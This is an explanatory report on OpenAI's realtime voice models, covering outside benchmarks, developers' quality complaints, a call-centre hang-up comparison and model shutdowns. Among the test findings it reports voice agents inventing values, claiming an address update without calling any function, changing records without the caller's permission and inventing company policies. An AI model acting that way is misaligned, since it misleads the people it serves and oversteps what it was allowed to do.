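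OpenAI reported a score of 82.8% for gpt-realtime in August 2025. A 5% gain would put gpt-realtime-1.5 at 87.8% if it means percentage points, 86.9% if it is relative to the old score, or 83.7% if it means 5% fewer errors. But heise online's *OpenAI*, a news report on the May 2026 release of GPT-Realtime-2, gives OpenAI's score for gpt-realtime-1.5 as 81.4%, 1.4 points below the old model. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* also has the newer model slightly behind, at 81.4% against 83.3%.

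OpenAI did not mention the February figure or explain the discrepancy in its May announcement. The most likely reason is a change in the test set-up. Both scores OpenAI used in May match Artificial Analysis' to the decimal, but its 2025 score for gpt-realtime does not. OpenAI may have calculated the February gain from its own runs, with different instructions or a different grader, and later switched to Artificial Analysis' results. It may also have compared gpt-realtime-1.5 with a baseline other than the 82.8% it published in August.

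Chance could account for a gap of 1.4 or 1.9 points, which is 14 or 19 questions out of 1,000, so the published scores don't establish that gpt-realtime-1.5 reasons worse than gpt-realtime. But they are evidence against a gain of five percentage points, which should have been visible in Artificial Analysis' results for the two models.

The next model, GPT-Realtime-2, showed a much clearer improvement, but it depended on how much reasoning developers set the model to do before answering. It scored 96.6% at high effort but 71.8% at minimal effort, almost ten points below gpt-realtime-1.5. OpenAI's "15.2% higher" figure applies only to high effort, and the default is low. More reasoning also meant a longer wait. According to Latent Space, Artificial Analysis initially measured an average of 2.33 seconds to the first sound at high effort and 1.12 at minimal effort. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard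 now lists 1.14 seconds for high effort and 0.81 for gpt-realtime-1.5.

GPT-Realtime-2.1, the next update, scored 95.8% at high effort and 86.8% at minimal effort. The leader, Ming-3.0-audio-flash, scored 99.8%, so this test leaves little room to distinguish the best models.

### How well newer models collect exact details

OpenAI lists improved alphanumeric recognition and better handling of noise among the changes in the later GPT-Realtime-2.1, but this time gives no percentage. An outside test from September 2026, *Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), gives a better idea of how difficult the problem remains. It tested whether voice agents could collect one missing detail over the phone and save it exactly. *Tau-Elicitation* covered GPT-Realtime-2 at its minimal and highest reasoning settings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, but not gpt-realtime-1.5.

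The test has 200 tasks, 20 for each of ten types of detail, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, codes and medications. The agent calls a simulated customer, played by a text model with a synthetic voice, and asks for the missing value. Software compares the value the agent saved with the right one, character for character. Each agent did every task under three sound conditions: ordinary, noisy (with background noise, muffling and gaps in the audio), and one in which the customer interrupted and restarted sentences.

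Ray and Barres ran every test twice, with different instructions. The first set suggested spelling a value letter by letter when in doubt, but left the decision to the agent. The second required the agent to ask for the value, spell it or read it back, correct it and confirm it before saving. With four systems, 200 tasks and three conditions, the two runs came to 4,800 calls.

Without the routine, the systems completed 14% to 41% of the tasks under all three conditions. With it, they completed 37% to 54%, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. GPT-Realtime-2's completion rate rose from 15.0% to 45.5% at minimal reasoning and from 20.0% to 38.5% at the highest setting, so more reasoning helped only without the routine, when the agent had to choose its own approach. In the first condition alone, with ordinary sound, the routine raised success by 15 to 37 percentage points across the four systems.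 That is more than OpenAI's 10.23% however that figure is read, though the models and the test were different. A shop that wants fewer wrong order numbers would probably do better to revise its agent's instructions before switching models.

The agents often failed to correct a mistake even when they checked. At its highest setting and without the routine, GPT-Realtime-2 got 69% of values wrong at first. It checked 66% of those, and only 27% of the ones it checked ended up correct. Agents often repeated the same error or replaced it with an invented value. They recovered most often, 35% of the time, when they both asked for the spelling and read the value back, compared with 10% when they did neither. The agents chose when to check, so these differences don't prove that checking caused the recovery.

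A text agent with the same tasks completed all 200, so the difficulty came from the speech. Human reviewers who examined 90 failed calls blamed the agent for 81 of them, and classed 42 of those as transcription errors. Without the routine, the systems saved 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers correctly in all three conditions, but 25% of codes, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medications. Dates and phone numbers have fixed formats that limit the possible answers, but if an agent has no list of medications, a medication name can be almost any string of sounds.

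A single successful test call is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. Ray and Barres ran GPT-Realtime-2 three times on all 200 tasks with ordinary sound, the highest reasoning setting and the routine. It completed between 74.5% and 77% of the tasks in each run, but only 103 of the 200 in all three.

These callers spoke English, answered what the agent asked and spelled accurately, so real calls may well go worse. Many real calls also involve more than one detail. When the agent had to collect three details, only 53% of calls ended with all three correct, even with the routine. Checking each value as it arrived and asking again after an error raised the success rate on calls with several details from 64% to 82%.

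## How often the model completes spoken tasks in outside tests

If a customer says "Cancel order B7D-419", the task is complete once the shop's system shows that order as cancelled and nothing else has changed. The agent has to hear the request correctly, call the right function with the right arguments, and then tell the customer the true result.

An agent can do three of these correctly and still fail. Suppose it hears the number correctly, chooses cancel_order and passes "B7D-419", but the function returns an error because the parcel has already left the warehouse. If the agent then tells the customer that the order is cancelled, the parcel will arrive anyway. The agent would still pass a test that checked only the function call.

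Three outside tests published between March and May 2026 included gpt-realtime-1.5. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) played recorded requests to six voice systems and checked their function calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) and *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) had simulated customers hold whole conversations with the agents, then compared the final state of a test database with the expected state.

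| Test | Tasks | Who speaks to the agent | What counts as completion | gpt-realtime-1.5 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 100 | Recorded people | Right functions, right arguments | 60% |
| Ray and colleagues | 278 | Simulated callers | Right final database, and the caller has the necessary information | 49% with clear sound, 35% in realistic conditions |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | 213, five times each | Simulated callers | Right final database | 74% |

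### Requests with hesitations and corrections

Lin and colleagues asked 12 English speakers, some with Korean or Russian backgrounds, to act out scenarios in their own words. The 100 recordings contain the "um"s, pauses and changes of mind that synthetic speech usually lacks. Most speakers used a built-in microphone, in rooms that ranged from quiet to mildly noisy.

The systems could call 11 mock functions for travel, banking, housing searches and online orders. Each function returned a fixed result immediately, so any delay came from the voice system or the network. The main measures work as follows:

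- Tool selection is an F1 score, which falls when the agent misses a function it needs or calls one it doesn't. An agent that makes the two calls a request needs, plus one unnecessary call, scores 0.8.
- For argument accuracy, the language model GPT-4o compares each argument with the expected one. It accepts "Vegas" for "Las Vegas", different date formats, and numbers within 5%.
- For response quality, GPT-4o reads a transcript of the agent's speech and judges whether it fulfilled the request. Completing two parts out of three scores zero.
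- A task passes if the agent calls exactly the expected functions and gets every argument right. The paper says that passing takes three conditions but lists only these two. It also says that Gemini Live 3.1 lost passes by staying silent after correct calls, so the third condition may be that the agent replies at all.
- Completion time runs from the end of the request to the start of the actual answer, so a filler such as "Let me check" doesn't stop the clock.

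The paper calls OpenAI's model "GPT-Realtime", but its footnote links to the page for gpt-realtime-1.5. The chained pipeline consisted of Whisper for speech recognition, GPT-4o, and speech synthesis, all from OpenAI.

| System | Tasks passed | Tool selection | Argument accuracy | Response quality | Replied | Interrupted the speaker | Seconds to the answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
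| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 60% | 0.876 | 0.680 | 0.792 | 96% | 13.5% | 6.89 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 0.817 | 0.588 | 0.718 | 78% | 19.2% | 4.25 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 0.786 | 0.593 | 0.554 | 92% | 14.1% | 7.26 |
| Chained pipeline | 45% | 0.803 | 0.562 | 0.600 | 100% | 33.0% | 10.12 |
| Grok | 43% | 0.797 | 0.542 | 0.617 | 94% | 25.5% | 6.65 |
| Ultravox 0.7 | 41% | 0.794 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 96% | 47.9% | 8.40 |

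gpt-realtime-1.5 led on accuracy, but its 0.876 for tool selection doesn't mean that it handled 88% of requests. It often chose the right function and then filled in a wrong argument, and one wrong argument fails the whole task. The gap can be much wider. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, a survey of how researchers test such systems, cite another speech-to-speech model, NemotronLabs VoiceChat, that scored 82.5% on tool selection but passed only 33% of tasks.

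The six-task lead over Gemini Live 3.1 could easily be due to chance. Treating the two results as independent samples of 100 gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference. The 15-task lead over the chained pipeline is just outside that margin.

gpt-realtime-1.5 passed 75% of the easy tasks, which needed one step, 59% of the medium ones and 43% of the hard ones. The subject made an even bigger difference. It passed 96% of the finance tasks but only 31% of the housing tasks, which every other system also found hardest.

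The effect of hesitant speech is less clear because each category is small. gpt-realtime-1.5 passed 70% of recordings with hesitations, 67% with false starts (where the speaker abandons one request for another), 62% with fillers such as "um", 59% with self-corrections and 56% with pauses. The self-correction figure works out to 10 passes out of 17, so one more pass would have raised it by about six points.

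gpt-realtime-1.5 passed 59% of the tasks with self-corrections, almost the same as its overall pass rate, although Lin and colleagues present self-corrections as the hardest problem for all the systems. The other systems had much more trouble with them, with pass rates from 47% for Gemini Live 2.5 down to 18% for the chained pipeline.

In one recording, the speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. gpt-realtime-1.5 called its first function about two and a half seconds after the speaker had finished, and was the only system whose functions, arguments and spoken answer were all correct. Gemini Live 3.1 called the function more than two seconds before the speaker finished, and searched for flights to Rome. The chained pipeline also searched for Rome because, according to the paper, Whisper finalised its transcript before the correction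 arrived.

Acting early saves time when the speaker doesn't change their mind. Gemini Live 3.1 and gpt-realtime-1.5 both correctly completed a clear request to convert dollars to euros, change a payment account and check a card's benefits, but Gemini Live 3.1 took 3.92 seconds and gpt-realtime-1.5 took 9.20.

On average, gpt-realtime-1.5 took 3.89 seconds to call its first function and 6.36 seconds to start speaking. It seldom used a filler, so most speakers would have heard about six seconds of silence. That is a long wait on the phone, though the chained pipeline took nearly nine seconds.

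Besides its small sample, the test has other limits as a guide to performance on a real phone line. The recordings are single requests followed by background sound, so an agent that sensibly asks "Did you say B or D?" gets no answer. The mock functions never fail or time out. The paper does not report whether GPT-4o's judgements were checked against human ones. The 5% tolerance, as written, makes no exception for account or order numbers. All six systems ran through the same software framework, LiveKit, from one server region, which may have affected the delays. The chain was also a weak example of its kind by 2026, because it used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

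### From text to voice

Ray and colleagues adapted their 278 tasks from an existing text test, which makes it possible to compare voice and text agents on the same work. The tasks cover retail, airlines and telecoms. A customer might want to return one item, change another and correct an address in one call. GPT-4.1 wrote the customer's lines, and a speech synthesiser spoke them. The agents had instructions to ask customers to spell out names, email addresses and identifiers.

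GPT-5, a text model that reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the tasks in text. gpt-realtime-1.5 completed 49% by voice with clear audio, while xAI's voice model completed 51% and Google's completed 31%.

Speech probably accounts for only part of the 36-point gap, because GPT-5 is also a stronger model. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% of the tasks in text, five points more than gpt-realtime-1.5 did by voice. The pattern is clearest on the telecom tasks, where GPT-5 completed 90%, GPT-4.1 34% and gpt-realtime-1.5 28%. On the retail tasks, where reasoning made less difference, they completed 81%, 76% and 71% respectively.

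Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls from all three voice systems. The calls involved tasks that text models could complete or that most of the voice systems could complete with clear sound. The reviewers attributed 77 failures to the agent and 14 to the simulated customer. Among the agents' errors, 29 were in logic and 26 were in transcription. Identifying the customer was the most common obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after the customer had spelled them out, much as in the *Tau-Elicitation* test. In one call, the agent told the customer that it had updated a shipping address without calling any function.

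### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ray and colleagues repeated the calls under conditions they describe as realistic, with background noise, gaps in the audio, varied accents, coughs and interruptions. gpt-realtime-1.5's completion rate fell from 49% to 35%. For the retail tasks, they also added each difficulty separately.

| Condition, retail tasks | gpt-realtime-1.5 |
|---|---:|
| Clear sound, American accents | 71% |
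| With noise and gaps | 67% |
| With varied accents | 60% |
| With interruptions, coughs and asides | 57% |
| With all of these | 45% |

Interruptions and asides did the most harm, while noise alone did little. The measures of conversation suggest this may be because gpt-realtime-1.5 reacts to sounds it should ignore. It responded to almost every turn and stopped almost every time a caller interrupted, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the sounds that called for no response, such as "mm-hmm", a cough, or "hold on" said to someone else in the room. The other two systems ignored more than half. A developer whose customers call from busy homes might gain more from adjusting the turn detection than from looking for a model that recognizes speech better.

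The accent result is less certain. Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices with accents from Bangladesh, China, Senegal and India, and warn that the findings are only indicative. Bogavelli and colleagues found no significant loss for gpt-realtime-1.5 with French-accented voices. Café noise lowered its task completion by 5.5 points, also not a significant change. The accent and noise together lowered it by about nine points, compared with an average of 19 points for the chained systems in the same test. This difference supports one argument for a single speech model, although some chained systems lost little and the test used only one accent and one kind of noise.

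### Breaking the rules on the way to the right result

In *EVA-Bench*, gpt-realtime-1.5 scored 74% for task completion, the highest of 12 systems. A chained system built around Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.3 percentage points behind, and gpt-realtime-mini scored 34.5%. The tasks came from airline service, healthcare administration and IT support, and many required the agent to take down licence numbers, confirmation codes or employee identifiers.

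Because an agent can leave the database in the right state and still treat the caller badly, Bogavelli and colleagues also scored whether it followed the company's rules, kept to the facts, and spoke names and numbers correctly. A language model flagged at least one breach of policy in 69% of gpt-realtime-1.5's calls. Common breaches across the 12 systems included changing a record without the caller's permission and inventing a policy. Although the pass mark tolerated lesser breaches, applying it reduced the share of successful calls from 74% to 47%.

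That is still close to the best result, 50%, which came from a chain built around GPT-5.4. But the chain took over five seconds to respond on turns with a function call, compared with 2.4 seconds for gpt-realtime-1.5. No system passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and the caller's experience, and gpt-realtime-1.5 was the only one to exceed 40% on both.

gpt-realtime-1.5 rarely misread numbers aloud, and scored highest of all the systems on this measure, but a caller could hardly have noticed the mistakes it did make. It dropped the last digit of a ten-digit registration number, turned 358607 into 35807, and read the policy number PDZP6L as PBZP6L. A customer who wrote down that policy number would find out only when they next tried to use it.

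The test ran every scenario five times, so it also shows how consistent the model was. gpt-realtime-1.5 passed 71% of the scenarios at least once. The estimated chance of passing a scenario all five times was 28%, averaged over the scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, with a 47% chance of success each time, the chance of passing all five times would have been about 2%. The model was therefore dependable on some kinds of call and poor on others, so developers need to find out how it performs on the kinds they handle.

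*EVA-Bench* used synthetic callers who spoke only English and didn't systematically interrupt. All the systems ran with default turn detection and prompts that weren't tuned for them, so a careful developer could probably get better results. The researchers did check their automatic judges, which agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. They also discarded and reran calls in which the simulated customer went off script.

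### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

The results for gpt-realtime-1.5 range from 35% to 74%, mostly because the tests differ. A wrong argument that GPT-4o would accept in one test would leave the database wrong in another. Callers in Ray and colleagues' test can spell a name again, which isn't possible in a test that uses recordings. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that a system with 65% in one test is better than gpt-realtime-1.5 with 60% in another.

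Even scores on tests with the same name may not be comparable. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba, gives the company's model a score of 82% on an adaptation of *τ-Voice* in which the model and the caller take turns and the model answers in text. That score can't be compared with the 49% that gpt-realtime-1.5 got while speaking in a live conversation.

Average delays for gpt-realtime-1.5 vary across the tests as much as accuracy does, at 0.90, 1.80 and 6.89 seconds. The 0.90-second figure averages the time the model takes to start replying and the time it takes to stop when interrupted. The 1.80-second figure is the average wait for any reply, including simple ones, and the 6.89-second figure is the average wait for the substantive answer to a request that needed functions. The tests also used different software and connections.

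Negi and colleagues reviewed 136 works published up to October 2026 and declined to pool or rank their results because the datasets, procedures and reporting differ too much. They found that only 13 of 91 evaluation works checked the final state of an outside system or a record of the actions taken. The rest relied on weaker evidence, such as whether a function call looked right or a judge rated the reply well. Of the 21 works that tested whether an agent achieved a real result, only five used human speech. No test of gpt-realtime-1.5 described here combines human speech with a check of the final database.

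### What early customers reported

OpenAI also shared customer reports in *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API*. Genspark, whose AI agent makes phone calls for its users, reported that connection rates had nearly doubled, "up to 66%", and that errors on calls had halved. Sendbird, which sells customer-service agents, praised the model's handling of interruptions.

Genspark's first figure is hard to interpret. The 66% could be the new connection rate, which would make the old one a little over a third, or it could be the size of the increase, in which case the rate didn't nearly double. "Up to" suggests it is the best case rather than the average. A connection could mean that someone answered, that the call didn't drop, or that the agent reached the right person, and the voice model can influence only some of these.

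Halving the errors could mean going from 40 bad calls in a hundred to 20, or from two to one. The thread doesn't define an error or give the number of calls. It also omits which model Genspark used before and whether the company changed its prompts or software at the same time. OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

Sendbird gives no figure for its claim, and "handling interruptions" covers several abilities. Negi and colleagues treat stopping the speech, resuming it and restoring the task as separate outcomes. gpt-realtime-1.5 was excellent at stopping in Ray and colleagues' test, but it also stopped for coughs. Sendbird may have seen progress on any of these.

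None of the outside tests included the older gpt-realtime, so they can't confirm or refute either company's claim of improvement. A developer in the launch thread compared the two models on randomly assigned calls to a French call centre, and more callers hung up on the new one.

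## Voice quality, and why some customers kept the older model

The developer who compared the two models on French calls thought people hung up because of how gpt-realtime-1.5 sounded. The outside tests mostly scored words, function calls, database records and delays, so an agent with an unpleasant voice could still do well.

Callers hear intonation, accent, emotion and pace as well as words. Intonation is the rise and fall of pitch. In French, as in English, raising the pitch at the end of "you have your order number" turns the statement into a question. Accent is the pronunciation that marks a speaker as coming from Paris or Antwerp, or as a foreigner. Emotion comes through in tone of voice and in sounds such as laughter. Pace is the speed of speech and the placing of pauses. Linguists group pitch, stress and timing together as prosody.

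### OpenAI's claims and developers' complaints

According to Neowin, OpenAI said gpt-realtime-1.5 would produce smoother, more conversational speech with better pacing and prosody. OpenAI gave percentages for transcription, reasoning and instruction following, but not for speech quality. Several developers in *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API* said the new model sounded worse, though they often agreed that it was better at performing tasks.

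| Use | What the developer praised | What sounded worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for Dutch and Flemish clients | Letters and digits, faster tool calls | Intonation | Many clients preferred the older model |
| French call centre | Letters and digits, faster tool calls, handling of corrections | Intonation | Not stated |
| Hebrew | Letters and digits, more reliable tool calls | Flat, robotic delivery | Went back to gpt-realtime |
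| Japanese | Nothing specific | Robotic or foreign pronunciation | Went back to gpt-realtime |
| Training for hotel receptionists | Instruction following, tool calls | Accents and emotion | Stayed on gpt-realtime |

The Dutch and Hebrew developers both tried to fix the voice by changing their prompts. The Hebrew developer tried filler words, emotion tags and descriptions of the agent's personality, but could not get the new model to match the old one, which had needed none of them. The Japanese team said the model often sounded like a westerner speaking Japanese.

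gpt-realtime-1.5 had trouble laughing in any language. When a developer's prompt told the models to laugh hysterically, gpt-realtime laughed, but gpt-realtime-1.5 said the words "laugh hysterically" aloud.

The hotel training tool depended on the model's voice because trainee receptionists practised on virtual guests with different accents and personalities. Its developer found that gpt-realtime-1.5 had lost nearly all of the accents. In March 2026 the developer started a separate thread on OpenAI's forum, where one reply described a voice that changed pitch and speed during calls for no apparent reason, and another compared the model to "a disaffected AI bored with its job".

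These developers had some reason to expect an expressive voice. When OpenAI launched gpt-realtime in 2025, it promoted the model's ability to sound "friendly with a French accent", as The Decoder reported, and VentureBeat noted a similar example. The hotel tool depended on this ability.

OpenAI's claims and the complaints could both be accurate. OpenAI also advertised better multilingual accuracy, but a model can understand Hebrew better, or switch to another language less often, and still speak Hebrew with a worse accent. The prosody may have improved in English and worsened in other languages. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's test recordings or ratings.

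The posts don't show how common the problem was. Only about ten developers complained across the two threads, and the hotel developer posted nearly the same text in both. Developers have more reason to post when their product gets worse than when it works, and a few participants were pleased with the new model. But teams working separately in Dutch, French, Hebrew and Japanese described much the same fault, so a mistake in one team's settings is unlikely to be the cause.

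### The French call-centre comparison

The French developer was the only one in the thread to publish figures from live calls. At the call centre, a voice agent spoke with customers who had waited too long in the queue, so that the centre could decide whether to move them up, and then transferred the call. The developer randomly assigned calls to gpt-realtime or gpt-realtime-1.5, with the same prompts and tools.

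| | gpt-realtime | gpt-realtime-1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions | 716 | 507 |
| Transferred after the agent finished | 642 | 429 |
| Caller hung up on the agent | 74 | 78 |
| Share who hung up | 10.3% | 15.4% |

The difference is 5.1 percentage points, or about one extra hang-up for every twenty callers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small increase in the hang-up rate to a near doubling.

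The developer gave a p-value of 0.008, which matches the figures, and described it as 99.2% confidence. A p-value of 0.008 means that if callers were equally likely to hang up on either model, a gap at least this large would appear in about 0.8% of such comparisons. The 99.2% is not the probability that the new voice drove callers away. The calculation accounts only for chance and assumes that the two groups of callers were otherwise alike.

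The group sizes cast some doubt on that assumption. If the developer meant to divide the 1,223 sessions evenly, each model should have had about 611, with a standard deviation of about 17. The actual split is about six standard deviations from even, which would happen by chance only a few times in a billion.

The developer doesn't state the intended split, and the uneven session counts may have an innocent explanation. A 60/40 split would give about 734 and 489 sessions, close to the actual numbers, and a cautious developer might well send fewer calls to an untried model.

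But if the split was meant to be even, about 209 sessions with gpt-realtime-1.5 are missing. If all of them ended in a transfer, the new model's hang-up rate would be 78 out of 716, or 10.9%, and the difference would almost disappear. If they were callers who gave up before the software logged the session, the true difference would be much larger than the reported one. The new model may also have had fewer sessions because it ran for fewer days. In that case, its callers might have faced longer queues, which would presumably make them quicker to hang up.

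Even a sound random split would not show that intonation was the cause. The developer did not change the prompts, which were presumably written for gpt-realtime. The Dutch team had found that gpt-realtime-1.5 talked more about its actions, so the French callers may have heard more chatter while they waited for a human. The new model also tends to stop talking when it hears coughs or background speech, though gpt-realtime may have done the same. Some callers will have hung up for reasons unrelated to the model.

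The developer listened to some of the recordings and heard less natural intonation and less confident callers. This evidence is useful, but the developer presumably knew which model was speaking. A fairer check would have had French speakers rate recordings without knowing which model they were hearing.

The table also lists every session as either a transfer or a hang-up, so technical failures such as dropped connections must have been counted as one of these or left out. The post does not say whether the developer fixed the length of the test in advance. Stopping a test when a difference looks convincing makes a low p-value more likely.

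The result is a good reason for a French call centre to run its own comparison before changing models. More callers probably left when they got gpt-realtime-1.5 on this phone line with these prompts. The voice is a plausible cause, since other developers also complained about it, but the figures alone can't separate it from other possible causes.

### GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Realtime-2.1

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May 2026, ten weeks after gpt-realtime-1.5, according to its changelog. The new model can reason before it answers, and developers choose among five levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI warns on its *gpt-realtime-2* page that more effort can use more output tokens. Audio costs the same as before, but the price of text output rose from $16 to $24 per million tokens.

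The context window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, of which up to 32,000 can be output. If the instructions took up 20,000 tokens, nine minutes of speech could fill the old window. The new one would hold the same instructions and a full 60-minute session, which uses about 54,000 audio tokens.

OpenAI also said that GPT-Realtime-2 controlled its tone better and could, for example, speak calmly while fixing a problem or sound upbeat after a success. Developers can have it say a short phrase such as "let me check that" before a longer task, which would fill some of the silence that gpt-realtime-1.5 left in Lin and colleagues' test.

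OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2.1 and a smaller version, GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, on 6 July. It listed improvements in recognising letters and digits and in handling silence, noise and interruptions, but did not mention intonation or accent. OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* page describes the small model as distilled, meaning that OpenAI trained it on the output of a larger one. It has the same 128,000-token window as the full-size model, and its audio costs a little under a third as much.

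### Whether the later models sounded better

GPT-Realtime-2 seems to have been an improvement in English. In *New Realtime Voice Models in the API*, a developer who is not a native English speaker found it clearer and better paced than earlier models. Another called its English flawless but complained of a heavy accent in Hebrew.

Developers also complained about GPT-Realtime-2's speech in other languages. In *Gpt-realtime-2 voice is extremely slow (speaking slowly)*, one developer found it less fluent in conversation than gpt-realtime-1.5 in Spanish and Catalan, and said the difference was less obvious in English. Another thought its French accent was much worse than gpt-realtime-1.5's, which French callers had already disliked. The same developer found GPT-Realtime-2 much better at following directions and calling tools, and it no longer changed from a female to a male voice during a call,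 as gpt-realtime-1.5 occasionally did.

That thread also shows why this kind of evidence needs caution. The person who started it complained that the new model spoke at half the proper speed, and two other developers agreed. The prompt turned out to contain the instruction "speak slowly", which explains the first complaint but not the accents.

Nobody in these threads compared the original gpt-realtime with its successors in a blind listening test, and nobody reported on Dutch or Japanese. For French and Hebrew, the few accounts suggest that GPT-Realtime-2 did not restore the lost quality. There is less evidence about GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI's release notes mention no change to its speech, which is weak evidence that it stayed about the same.

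OpenAI did more about accents in its separate full-duplex line, which began with GPT-Live-1. Guyot (2026), in *Fini l’accent américain ! ChatGPT s’offre deux voix françaises beaucoup plus naturelles*, reports that the updated GPT-Live-1.1 brought thirteen new voices to ChatGPT in October, two of them made for French. The model became available to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That article covers the model's handling of letters, digits and instructions but not the new voices, so it is unclear whether developers got the French voices.

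### When gpt-realtime-1.5 became the older model

By the summer, some customers preferred gpt-realtime-1.5 to its successor, GPT-Realtime-2. A team that runs a booking agent for medical consultations described its experience in *Gpt-realtime-2 splits acknowledgment + next-step into separate turns, causing 5-20s caller silence*. The newer model would tell a caller that it was going to check availability, then stop without checking. In one call the silence lasted more than 20 seconds, until the caller asked what was going on. The team changed its software, prompt and turn detection, but the problem persisted until it went back to gpt-realtime-1.5, which fixed it immediately.

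Another developer in the same thread, whose agent speaks Danish, also went back to the older model after finding that GPT-Realtime-2 often stopped in the middle of a sentence. The developer later traced the fault to OpenAI's content filter, which was blocking harmless replies.

Tool calls could also get worse with the newer models. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a developer at WebPlanning-AI, which sells voice-controlled scheduling software, reported results from the company's own set of spoken commands. The older gpt-realtime handled 98 to 100% of them correctly, gpt-realtime-1.5 about 75%, and GPT-Realtime-2 at most 20%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did even worse. The developer blamed the newer models' tendency to talk before acting and to interpret parameters more freely than the instructions allowed.

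These numbers conflict with the praise for tool calling in the launch thread and with Zillow's experience. Zillow, a property company that tested GPT-Realtime-2 before its release, reported a 95% success rate on its hardest test calls, up from 69%. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Zillow reached 95% after optimising its prompt, while WebPlanning-AI had based its whole system on gpt-realtime since November 2025, so its test favoured that model. The developer doesn't give the number of commands or mention rewriting the prompts for each model.

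### The shutdown of gpt-realtime

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers who stayed on gpt-realtime can use it only until 20 January 2027, when the company will shut it down. OpenAI notified them on 20 July 2026.

In its list of planned shutdowns in November 2026, OpenAI recommends GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the replacement. gpt-realtime-1.5 was not on the list. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. A notice in December 2026 would therefore normally leave gpt-realtime-1.5 running until June 2027 or later.

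The shutdown removes the option that most of the dissatisfied developers had chosen, and each of the alternatives has a drawback.

- GPT-Realtime-2.1 has the longest future of the turn-based models, but developers will probably have to rewrite their prompts, and the accent may be no better.
- gpt-realtime-1.5 is closer to the old model in design and price. For the Hebrew and Japanese teams, though, it means adopting the voice they rejected, and perhaps moving again within a year or so.
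- GPT-Live-1.1 may offer better voices, but it needs a separate text model and charges by the minute, so switching involves rebuilding part of the system.
- In a chained pipeline, the developer can pick a speech synthesiser that sounds right in Dutch or Hebrew, and keep it when the text model changes. It would have to come from another company, or be one the developer runs, since OpenAI is shutting down its own dedicated speech synthesis models on 6 January 2027.

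OpenAI also says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. It publishes no price and tells interested developers to contact its sales team. This option is more likely to suit a large call centre than a small company.

With the smaller models, these moves can follow one another quickly. In *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, a company that supplies phone agents in Romania objected to losing the October 2025 version of gpt-realtime-mini, which it had chosen after thousands of hours of testing. OpenAI had scheduled that version for shutdown on 23 July 2026 and recommended the December version instead. In the company's tests, the December version spoke worse Romanian and wrongly told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department. Three days before the July shutdown date, OpenAI announced that it would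 shut down the December version too, on 20 January 2027.

The company could not move up to GPT-Realtime-2 because its agents had to stay cheaper than Romanian call-centre workers, and it estimated that the newer model would cost three times as much. GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, released after that estimate, solves the price problem, but developers have reported other problems with it. One found that it understood Portuguese names better than the old mini model but stopped calling the function that registers an order. Another, who runs a sales agent, said it kept announcing the next step of its script to the person on the phone.

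OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare output, delay and cost before they switch. For a voice agent, the comparison should also include hang-ups on real calls and native speakers' ratings of recordings, ideally with the model's name hidden. Reliably detecting a rise in the hang-up rate from 10% to 15% requires about 700 calls per model, and a rise from 10% to 12% requires nearly 4,000.

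## How WebSocket mode carries an agent's conversation

WebSocket mode, also released on 23 February 2026, changes how an agent program and OpenAI's servers exchange a conversation, without changing the model or its capabilities.

### Fixing a failing test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find a failing test and suggest a fix, as in an example from OpenAI's guide to WebSocket mode. The agent program and the code are on the developer's computer, and the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

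1. The program opens a WebSocket to the address that also takes ordinary Responses API requests, and presents its API key.
2. It sends a response.create message, which names the model and contains the developer's request and descriptions of the tools. One tool, get_test_results, returns the results of the tests.
3. The server sends back events while the model works. They include a tool call for get_test_results and finish with an event reporting that the response is complete. The tool call has an identifier, and so does the response as a whole.
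4. The program runs the tests. One of them, test_fizz_buzz, expected "FizzBuzz" for the number 15 and got "Fizz".
5. The program sends a second response.create message. It contains the test result, the identifier of the tool call and, in a field called previous_response_id, the identifier of the response. It leaves out the developer's request and the model's earlier output.
6. The model asks for another tool, such as one that edits a file, or writes its answer.

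Steps 3 to 5 then repeat over the same connection. The program sends further messages from the developer in the same way. In OpenAI's example, it sends "Now optimize it" together with the test result.

A response.create message contains nearly the same fields as an HTTP request to the API. OpenAI's *WebSocket events*, the reference page for these messages, lists a few differences. The program doesn't have to ask for streaming, because a WebSocket always streams. It can't use background mode, which lets a program start a long response and check on it later, so a program that needs to disconnect while the model works still has to use HTTP.

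### What the server keeps in memory

The short message in step 5 is enough because the server already has the rest of the conversation in a connection-local cache, an area of memory tied to that one WebSocket. Yu and Nathan list what it contains:

- the previous response
- the earlier input and output, including tool calls and their results
- the tool definitions
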